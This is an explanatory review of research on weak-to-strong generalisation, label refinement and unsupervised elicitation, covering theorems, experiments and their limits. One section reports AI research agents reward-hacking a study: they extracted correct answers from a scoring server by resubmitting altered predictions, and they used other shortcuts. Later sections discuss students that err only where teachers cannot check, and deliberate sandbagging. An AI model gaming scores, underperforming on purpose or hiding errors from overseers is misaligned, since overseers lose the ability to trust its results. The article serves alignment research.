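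A fairer test is to use the methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code. The code score is about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on what the student could do without training, and the student was much weaker at code.

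Anthropic then tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products. The improvement was half a point, which could be due to chance. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was based on the one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested at this scale. They suspect their implementation was at fault, because they asked the model only for a one-word choice between two answers, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct any labels. Letting it reason first might have worked better. But they also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

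### How the agents gamed the score

Several agents themselves engaged in reward hacking. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, some agents ran the programs to check whether they worked. Others grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which model's programs were more often right.

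One trick was to extract the correct answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one, and submitted them again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. To save effort, the agents did this only for the five questions they were least sure about.

The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The agents were like a capable student whose teacher can't watch everything it does. Wen and colleagues could catch the tricks because the methods were still simple enough to read and because correct answers existed. They expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that people find hard to check.

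A follow-up in August 2026 used tighter controls. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as flattery, deception and obedience to disguised harmful requests. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate model read their code before each run. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents didn't know about. On the seven behaviours for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. However, the researchers had no chance to refine their proposals, while each of the agents' results is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

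The follow-up used public tests with known answers in place of a weak teacher, so it is not a weak-to-strong experiment. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly because such tests exist. The accompanying summary, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, adds that nobody checked whether the improvements persist after extensive later training on other tasks.

### Students that behave well only where the teacher can tell

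So far, nothing in training has rewarded the student for making errors. But a student with some other goal could do what the teacher wants only where the teacher would notice if it didn't, and its average accuracy might still look good.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, created a mild version of this conflict. The student learned from a weak teacher which of two answers is less harmful. In some runs it also had a conflicting objective, for which it was either rewarded directly for leaning towards the more harmful answer or trained on examples that favoured helpfulness. Of the questions that a student without the second objective got right and a student with it got wrong, Yang and colleagues counted how many lay in the area that the student understood and the teacher did not. They counted a model as understanding a question if its confidence in the right answer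 was at least 75%.

In almost all of the experiments, the student lost some accuracy on questions that it understood and the teacher did not, although a student that loses accuracy ought to lose it first on questions it is unsure about. These questions made up a larger share of the losses as the gap between student and teacher widened. Placing a model of intermediate size between the two reduced the problem only somewhat.

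Yang and colleagues call this deception, which is a strong word for what they measured. The experimenters supplied the conflicting goal, and the score records only where the errors fall, so it gives no evidence that the student was aware of what its teacher knew. Part of the trend may also be arithmetic. The more the student knows that its teacher doesn't, the more errors would fall in that area even if they were scattered at random. The finding is still worrying because the teacher can't see these errors, whatever their cause.

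Researchers have also studied students that deliberately perform below their ability, which is known as sandbagging. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, trained models to underperform on mathematics, science and programming problems, then tried to undo this with only a weak supervisor. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked reliably. According to a summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, neither method was reliable alone. On its own, reinforcement learning almost always led the model to exploit the weak supervisor's errors, while fine-tuning fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

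This is the most encouraging result on uncooperative students, but it depends on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. A model that can tell the difference may do its best in training and go back to underperforming afterwards. As The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* points out, the tasks were also short, and a habit added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one a model developed by itself. In a long research project, a model would have many more chances to do poor work that looks like honest mistakes.

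### Success without an answer key

All of these experiments relied on access to the correct answers. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their students against the answers while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for a final test. The scoring server used the answers to guide the agents. Calculating the PGR also requires them, because the ceiling model is trained on them.

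People teaching a superhuman system would not have this answer key, and they could not assume that training had worked. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training with the same teacher and student recovered 46% of the gap on SciQ and 4% on BoolQ, and only a check against the correct answers revealed the difference. EleutherAI concludes that even when a student happens to learn what its teachers intended, the teachers need a source of truth more reliable than their own labels to confirm it.

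None of these experiments used human teachers, either. Burns and colleagues suggest an experiment in which eight- or nine-year-old children label examples for the strongest available model and adults know the correct answers. A language model is trained on enough human writing to predict many human mistakes, including children's, so the experiment would test whether a student imitates people more readily than it imitates small models. It would still provide little evidence about knowledge that no adult has.

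Teachers can look for some signs of success without an answer key. They can check whether a student contradicts itself, whether it gives the same verdict when they reverse the order of two answers, and whether it ever departs from their labels. The agents' method that scored 0.93 relied on a check of this kind. But a student can be consistent and still have learned the wrong thing. EleutherAI expects that a student trained repeatedly on its own corrected labels would settle on whatever distinction was most prominent to it, even if that distinction had nothing to do with the task.

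## Why a student can be more accurate than its labels

A student trained on faulty labels can become more accurate than the labels if it does not reproduce all their mistakes. Whether it reproduces them depends on how many there are and how they are distributed.

Suppose a student sorts 100 yes-or-no questions into ten groups of ten. All the questions in a group have the same right answer, and the student answers the whole group with its most common label. The teacher labels 30 of the 100 questions wrong. If three of those mistakes fall in each group, correct labels outnumber wrong ones seven to three, and the student answers all 100 questions correctly. If the mistakes fill three whole groups instead, the student repeats all 30. Both teachers are 70% accurate, but the PGR is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

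The student can also do worse than its teacher. If five groups contain six of the 30 mistakes each, wrong labels narrowly outnumber correct ones in those groups. The student then gets all 50 of those questions wrong, and the PGR is (50 − 70) / (100 − 70), or −0.67.

Real students don't have such neat groups, but they do learn from pretraining which inputs are alike. Since 2024, several theorems have made this idea precise.

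### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that predict a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. They measure error as the average squared difference between prediction and truth. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels is the misfit. They prove that

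student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the student can represent the truth exactly. Second, its possible predictions form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two is also possible. This holds when training adjusts only the last layer of a network. Third, training finds the possible prediction closest to the teacher's labels overall, as if the supply of labels were unlimited.

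The proof treats the truth, the teacher and the student as three points. The truth lies inside the convex set, the teacher may lie outside it, and the student is the point of the set nearest to the teacher. The angle at the student between the other two points is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

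The ten groups show what the theorem does and does not guarantee. Here the right answer counts as 1 and the wrong one as 0, and the student predicts the average label in each group.

| How the 30 mistakes fall | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error | Student's wrong answers after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in every group | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Six in each of five groups | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 50 |
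| Three whole groups | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 30 |

With six mistakes in each of five groups, the student's squared error is lower than its teacher's by exactly the misfit. But its prediction for those groups is 0.4, which rounds to the wrong answer, so it gets more questions wrong than its teacher did. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, the loss usually used to train classifiers. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging several student models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. The guarantee still applies only to the loss, though, and a model's loss can fall while its number of wrong answers rises.

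If the student can only approximate the truth, or is trained on a limited number of labels, the bound has extra error terms. The term for limited labels shrinks with the fourth root of their number, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels. In experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, the improvement still followed the misfit closely. For one property, Charikar and colleagues trained the same student separately on labels from eight teachers and ranked the resulting students by the teacher's error minus the misfit. The top-ranked student was also the most accurate. But all eight students had larger errors than the simple formula allows, by 0.04 to 0.17 on values of about 1, so the assumptions did not hold exactly.

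Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the student or its labels are right. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the misfit between the student and its labels matched the accuracy that the student lost. The larger network also isn't always the better one. With little pretraining data, the smaller network learned a more useful representation, and the larger one did worse than its teacher. A developer therefore has to know that the student's representation is better before treating its disagreement with the labels as progress.

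### Mistakes with correct neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) replaces the groups with neighbourhoods for classification. Two inputs might be neighbours if one paraphrases the other. Suppose the student gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours, and wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. The student then can't copy the wrong labels without also getting the neighbours wrong, which training penalises.

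Let α be the share of labels that are wrong. Let c measure how well the correct labels connect to the wrong ones: any large enough set of correctly labelled inputs that the student could get right must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and their share of the wrong labels must be more than c times the set's share of the correct ones. For a student that always agrees with itself across neighbours, and under some further conditions,

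student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

Disagreement with the labels worsens the bound in the neighbourhood formula but improves it in the misfit formula. The misfit formula assumes that training has found the best possible fit, so any remaining disagreement comes from labels the student cannot match. The neighbourhood formula also covers poorly trained students, which may disagree with correct labels too. A student that corrected every mistake and changed nothing else would disagree with exactly α of the labels. The neighbourhood formula guarantees that this student beats its teacher only if c is above two thirds.

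Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left it unlabelled. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained network that represents the meaning of sentences. The table covers the reviews the teacher labelled and shows the student's worst result in five runs.

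| True verdict of the review | Wrong labels | Estimated c | Limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The limits come from a sharper version of the formula, and they are estimates because checking every possible set of inputs is impractical. The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than its teacher on positive ones, where the wrong labels had fewer correct neighbours. It also learned to judge reviews the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. A student that only counted words could have matched the teacher's labels perfectly by looking only for "incredible" and "horrible", and would have learned nothing more.

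Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, suggest that the useful neighbours come from inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher understands, and a hard one, which only the student can use. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, give the example of recognising dogs, where a face might be easy to learn and a tail hard. If the teacher knows only faces, it will still correctly label a picture that shows both. The student can learn from that label what a tail looks like, and then recognise dogs in pictures that show only a tail, where the teacher has to guess.

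### Too few labels and too many

Labels can be useful even if they are barely better than guesses. If 10,000 people each answer the same question independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves a similar result for a student that sees each input only once. The teacher's accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows, and the student fits every label exactly, including the wrong ones. Depending on the number of labels, the student's accuracy on new inputs approaches either 100% or 50%.

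This works because each label contains a weak signal of the truth, and the relevant feature is more prominent in the student's representation than in the teacher's. With enough labels, the signal adds up, while the noise spreads over a huge number of minor features, where it does little harm on new inputs. With too few labels, the noise outweighs the signal. The theorem also implies that a student can't improve by teaching a copy of itself, because the copy's features are no better than its own.

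The jump from guessing to perfect accuracy comes from the idealised model, which requires the correct answer to depend on a single prominent feature. In small simulations, accuracy rose gradually. The theorem also applies only up to a certain number of labels. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the teacher far beyond that limit, once labels greatly outnumber the student's features, but they have not proved this.

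Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, show that imitation limits a wide range of training methods. An f-divergence is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and many common training losses belong to this family. Whichever f-divergence training uses, the student's error and the teacher's error differ by at most a constant times

√(disagreement between student and teacher)

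If disagreement falls from 0.04 to 0.01, this limit on the student's improvement halves. At zero disagreement, the student is exactly as good as its teacher. A different loss from the family can still help in practice, though none removes the limit. In the paper's experiments, two losses in the family consistently beat the usual cross-entropy loss, and another performed best when 10% to 40% of the weak labels had been corrupted.

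Oh and colleagues observed this whole process in an artificial version of the dog example. With plenty of data, the student reached almost perfect accuracy early in training, while it still disagreed with many of the labels. When they kept training it until it matched every label, its accuracy fell back to about the teacher's level. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline in reward modelling.

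### What pretraining contributes

In most of these results, the student has a better representation than its teacher before it trains on the labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without this head start, using a concept that simple statistics don't reveal and a student whose number of examples grows only in proportion to the dimension of the data. If the student starts from random parameters, it learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. If pretraining has already pointed it roughly in the right direction, training on weak labels brings it closer to the truth until the teacher's bias stops further progress.

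The proof covers only students that start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the type of network, although in simulations students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. The proof also models pretraining as a simple statistical procedure that finds the direction in which the data vary most, which helps only if that direction is relevant to the task.

Yao and colleagues then followed two language models through pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each version to judge which answers are more helpful or harmless, using labels from a smaller teacher model of the same family. The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia, failed to surpass their teacher. Later versions surpassed it by a growing margin, which eventually levelled off. The results correlated strongly with how well a simple classifier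 could detect the relevant concept in the model's internal activity.

The experiment supports the theory less strongly than its scale suggests. An early version of a large model was trained on little text and may simply be weaker than its teacher. Training on the labels adjusted only a final layer, so the students could use only features that pretraining had already produced, and the experiment could not show whether weak labels can create new features.

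In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), training can change the features themselves. Pretraining has already narrowed the location of the relevant feature to a small region of s dimensions within a much larger space of d dimensions. The student can then find the feature within that region from roughly s^1.5 examples labeled by the teacher. If s is 100 and d is 10,000, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, whereas a learner without this pretraining would need at least about 10,000.

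The proof describes pure elicitation, since the weak labels only point to a feature that the student had nearly learned in pretraining. But it guarantees only that the student will locate the feature about as precisely as the teacher has, so it doesn't explain why a student would surpass its teacher. The only experiments used artificial data.

A student can surpass its teacher without pretraining. Oh and colleagues' student does so from random settings, because it has a more capable type of network and its data contain many examples with both easy and hard patterns. Yao and colleagues grant that such cases exist and limit their claim to large language models. In the dog example, weak labels help create a skill, but only because tails and faces appear together in the pictures. The knowledge the teacher lacks comes from the data, and the teacher has to be right often enough on the examples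 that contain it.

### Learning what people would say

The students in these theorems correct their teachers because the teachers' mistakes are hard for the students to reproduce. Human mistakes may be easy to reproduce, as Burns and colleagues warned. Someone who thinks the seasons come from changes in the Earth's distance from the Sun will mislabel every question that depends on that belief, and so will everyone who shares it. Such a person resembles a teacher who gets whole groups wrong.

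Suppose people label 1,000 statements as true or false. They get 100 wrong because of shared misconceptions and another 20 through carelessness. A model that reports the truth disagrees with 120 labels. A model that reports what people believe disagrees with only the 20 careless ones, so training favours it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2022), which sets out the problem of getting models to report what they know, calls such a model a human simulator. The simulator may know the truth and use it for other purposes, but it still answers with what people believe.

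A majority vote among more people would remove only the 20 careless mistakes, and the human simulator would then fit the labels perfectly. Adding more statements of the same kind would not help either, because the truthful model would still fit the labels worse by the same proportion.

None of the theorems rules out a student that learns to copy its teacher's errors. The misfit bound still holds, but a student that can represent human beliefs can match the labels almost exactly, so the misfit is close to zero and the bound guarantees almost no improvement. In the neighbourhood account, a student that knows which beliefs are popular may treat two popular misconceptions as similar. Wrongly labelled examples then have mostly wrongly labelled neighbours. Wu and Sahai expect a student to eventually imitate its teacher if the teacher's characteristic error is moderately prominent among the student's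 features. A model trained on a large share of human writing probably has prominent features for what people believe.

These results show that a human simulator would fit human labels well, but not that training would produce one. A model may have a simpler or more prominent representation of truth than of popular opinion, and training that stops early may settle on the more prominent one. Experiments with small models as teachers can't show which representation a student would use if its teachers were human.

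### Why relabelling falls short

In label refinement, the student uses its own knowledge to correct the teacher's labels before training. It sees several questions with the teacher's answers, works out what kind of answer is wanted, and writes new ones. Developers then train it on the new answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under their assumptions, neither label refinement nor ordinary training on weak labels is the best possible method.

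One explanation treats a language model as a mixture of answering styles, called latent concepts. The model might answer a mathematics question like a careful tutor or like a hasty forum post. Pretraining gives the model all the styles it needs but in the wrong proportions, which fine-tuning has to correct. The teacher's answers indicate the right proportions, but they are poor examples of each style.

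Ordinary training fits a combination of the pretraining data and the weak answers. Since both are biased, their combination generally is too, however many examples there are. Refinement avoids copying the teacher's wording, but the student may misjudge which style the teacher's answers represent. Suppose 80% of answers should be in the tutor's style, and the student mistakes each style for the other 10% of the time. The share of new answers in the tutor's style is then

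0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

More labels of the same kind won't recover the missing six percentage points, but someone who knew the rate of confusion could work backwards from 74% to 80%. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a method based on deconvolution, which means undoing a known distortion, reaches the right answers in their model. They describe the method as idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning, because its purpose is to show that current methods leave room for improvement.

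In Somerstep and colleagues' experiment on school-level arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the answers of weaker models. Refined labels worked better, but not as well as high-quality answers. The researchers' proof treats a model as a mixture of styles, which is why it can reach a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary training than the misfit bound does. The student in the misfit bound can represent the truth and nothing forces it to absorb the teacher's bias, whereas the student in the mixture model can adjust its styles to match the biased answers. Which description better fits a real language model probably depends on the task.

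### Elicitation needs something to elicit

Weak labels can be very effective at selecting among distinctions a student already makes. Suppose pretraining has given a student 1,000 plausible ways to divide answers into good and bad. Picking one takes about ten bits of information. A yes-or-no label that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits if the mistakes are random, so in principle fewer than a hundred labels could be enough. But if the mistakes are systematic, the labels may identify the wrong distinction, and adding more will only make the student more confident in it.

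If the right distinction isn't among the 1,000, the student can't use these labels to select it. It would have to build the distinction from the data, as with the dogs' tails, and would need many examples in which the teacher is right for simpler reasons. There may be no such examples for a superhuman judgement about, say, the safety of an unfamiliar chemical process, because people might be wrong or guessing in every case that depends on it. So the theory gives little reason to expect weak labels to create abilities that pretraining has not supplied or nearly supplied.

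For a developer, the source of the labeling mistakes matters more than the number of labels. Ten thousand more labels from people with the same misconception are less useful than a few hundred reliable ones on the questions where that misconception matters. The human simulator and the truthful model answer those questions differently, so a developer can use reliable labels to distinguish them. But somebody has to find those questions first, which is hard for people who share the misconception.

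## Training only on what people can check, or without human labels

A teacher whose labels are unreliable on hard questions can train a student without those labels in two ways. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the teacher labels only easy questions, where people rarely make mistakes, and relies on the student to apply the skill to harder ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels. The student labels the questions itself, guided by how well its answers fit together.

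### A grader trained on easy mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used the MATH collection of competition problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and supplied worked solutions. For levels 4 and 5 they supplied only the questions, as if nobody could solve them. They expected the skill of judging solutions to carry over better than the skill of writing them, and proceeded in three steps:

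1. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on solutions to the easy problems.
2. They trained a grader, a reward model that marks each step of a solution as right or wrong, also on easy problems only.
3. The first model then practised on problems of all levels with reinforcement learning. The grader marked its work, and a program checked final answers on the easy problems only.

The table shows accuracy on 500 test problems. ChatGPT had written the worked solutions, standing in for human teachers.

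| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Solutions to problems of all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, no grader | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The last two rows start from the model in the first row. The final score slightly exceeded the 33.0% of an earlier system that had supervision at every level. But the percentages imply that 262 of the test problems were hard, and that the number of these solved rose from 39 to 42. The number of easy problems solved rose from 105 to 128, so 23 of the 26 additional problems solved were of the kind the teachers could label. A different training method reached the same scores using the grader on easy problems alone. When Sun and colleagues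 added the hard problems, that method's accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%.

The grader was more clearly useful for choosing among finished attempts. Sun and colleagues trained a grader on introductory programming problems, then had it pick the best of 16 programs that a model with 34 billion parameters wrote for each harder, interview-level problem. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of these problems, compared with 3.3% for a single attempt. Choosing among a few attempts also leaves less room for reward hacking than reinforcement learning does.

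### How far skill carries across difficulty levels

"Easy" in that experiment meant easy for people. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by what models get wrong. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, which gives every student an ability θ and every question a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer is

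1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a student whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. The "students" were language models, more than 4,000 for each of six sets of questions, whose results were already public. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and if the gap was wide enough, the model could do worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. The pattern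 varied between question sets. Training on a set of school science questions changed almost nothing, while on GSM8K the skill carried over to other difficulty levels moderately well in one family of models and hardly at all in another.

Human ideas of difficulty were a poor guide to what is hard for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH. Kordi and colleagues think this may explain why some earlier studies were more optimistic. Peter Hase and colleagues, for example, found in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. If many of the questions that people consider hard are easy for models, success on them is weak evidence that skills learned on easy questions carry over to harder ones.

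This mismatch is partly good news for a human teacher. The teacher is limited to questions people can label, but these evidently include some that are hard for models. The experiment also tested only fine-tuning on answers, so it doesn't show how far a grader's skill generalizes. And some of the training groups had only about 117 science questions each, which may be too few to teach much at any level.

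Training only on easy questions has another weakness, which better measures of difficulty cannot remove. A human simulator is a model that reports what people believe. On questions that people answer correctly, it fits the labels exactly as well as a truthful model does. The two models give different answers only on questions the teacher left out.

### Labels that predict one another

Unsupervised elicitation avoids human beliefs as a source of labels, though not as a part of what the model has read. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced the best-known recent method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for the set of labels with the highest score

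U = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label after reading the other examples with their labels. The first part is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest, which suggests that they all express one concept. The constant α, usually 50 at the start, sets how much this counts relative to contradictions.

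Suppose a model has to label four claims true or false: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. If the model labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, each label makes the others easier to predict, and it might give each a probability of 0.9. The first part of the score is then 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21. If it labels honesty and cheating as more harmless, the labels don't fit one idea of harmlessness. It might then give each a probability of 0.6, which lowers the first part of the score to about −102. The penalty for contradictions is meant to rule out a trivial solution, in which every claim gets the same label and all the labels are easy to predict.

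Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled, and gives it the label the model considers most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations of labels for the conflicting pair and takes the one with the highest score.
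4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), and then returns to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and declines. The search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 when T is 10, and less than a 1% chance when T is 1. Keeping some bad changes early helps the search recover from poor first guesses. It can also relabel earlier examples. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

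The model then learns from the finished labels, either through fine-tuning or from examples in its prompt. The table shows the accuracy it reached with each source of labels.

| Task | ICM's labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
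| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person's choice) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

The blog task is the most relevant to a student that has outgrown its teachers, because people are bad at it but the correct answers are known from the genders the bloggers stated. Five recruited annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning from their labels left much of the model's ability unused, while ICM's labels brought out almost as much of it as the correct answers did. Wen and colleagues call the model strongly superhuman at this task, though five annotators are a small sample of human ability. The annotators' labels were often wrong even though they were fully consistent with one another.

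Wen and colleagues also tried the method at commercial scale, using it to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from a reward model based on the stronger Claude 4 Opus, so neither people nor objective tests confirmed the result.

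### What the model has to know already

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who loves poems about the sun. They collected pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, counted that one as better, and had the model pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. The model judges poems by a standard it already has, and nothing in the unlabelled pairs showed that this reader used a different one. Anthropic's summary of the work adds that the method does not work with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt.

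Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain both the successes and this failure. They define coherence as the joint probability that a model gives to all its answers, which is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The model could compress a highly coherent set of answers into a short description. They prove that, among methods that combine some correct labels with a preference for short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from basing the descriptions on the probabilities closest to those of the process that generates the right answers. A pretrained model is usually the closest approximation available, so coherence helps only as far as pretraining taught the model the subject correctly. The theorem assumes some correct labels, and the paper offers a conjecture for the case without any.

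ICM's advantage over simpler methods may also be small. In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, came close to its results by having the model label examples and then feeding those labels back as examples for the next round. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label was already within a point of showing it correctly labelled ones, so much of the gain seems to come from learning the format of the task. The original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the scores of untrained models. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% without any training and 78% with correct labels, leaving only three points for any method to gain. (Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% and 80%.)

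Leaked label information may have inflated the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule for that dataset uses information about which answers to a question have the same label, true or false. Conflicting answers can't all be true, so if several of them must have the same label, the model can mark them all false without any knowledge of the subject.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on two tasks, although they used the published code and confirmed their settings with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it peaked near 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them they had similar problems, though a member of the original ICM team had replicated the findings with a different model and separate code. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the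 drop on Alpaca but, as in weak-to-strong training, finding the peak requires the correct answers.

### Three stress tests

Standard test questions are unusually favourable to these methods. The most prominent difference between the answers is usually whether they are true, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conditions one at a time. They tested the repeated-labelling method just described, which is a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and several kinds of probe (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input). One probe learned from an easy task with correct labels. They did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model.

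The first test added a distraction to arithmetic problems. The model had to pick which of two solutions was right after reading that a professor favoured one final answer, which was chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding odd punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than five points, and rewriting one in a different tense changed them by less than two. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

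Real data can contain such distractions without anyone planting them. When Canavan and colleagues tested methods for judging whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical basis for this weakness in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They studied an influential method that looks for a property on which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident scores. Truth fits this pattern, but they proved that arbitrary other properties can fit it too. For example, "the professor would agree" is true of one answer and false of its opposite.

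In the second test, Canavan and colleagues had the methods tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The training examples for this task were 99% or 100% safe, as they would be in most workplaces. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on the easy task never used the imbalanced examples, so they could not affect its training. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with a model of 8 billion. Imbalance did not always hurt on arithmetic, where several probes did as well or better when every solution in the training set was wrong, though they did much worse when every solution was right.

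The third test mixed arithmetic with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the arithmetic. A method that gave strong verdicts almost only on arithmetic would get close to 100%, while one that scored both kinds of question alike would get 50%. No method without correct labels for these questions reached 60%, even though some were good at the arithmetic. The accompanying summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, reports that the repeated-labelling method ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

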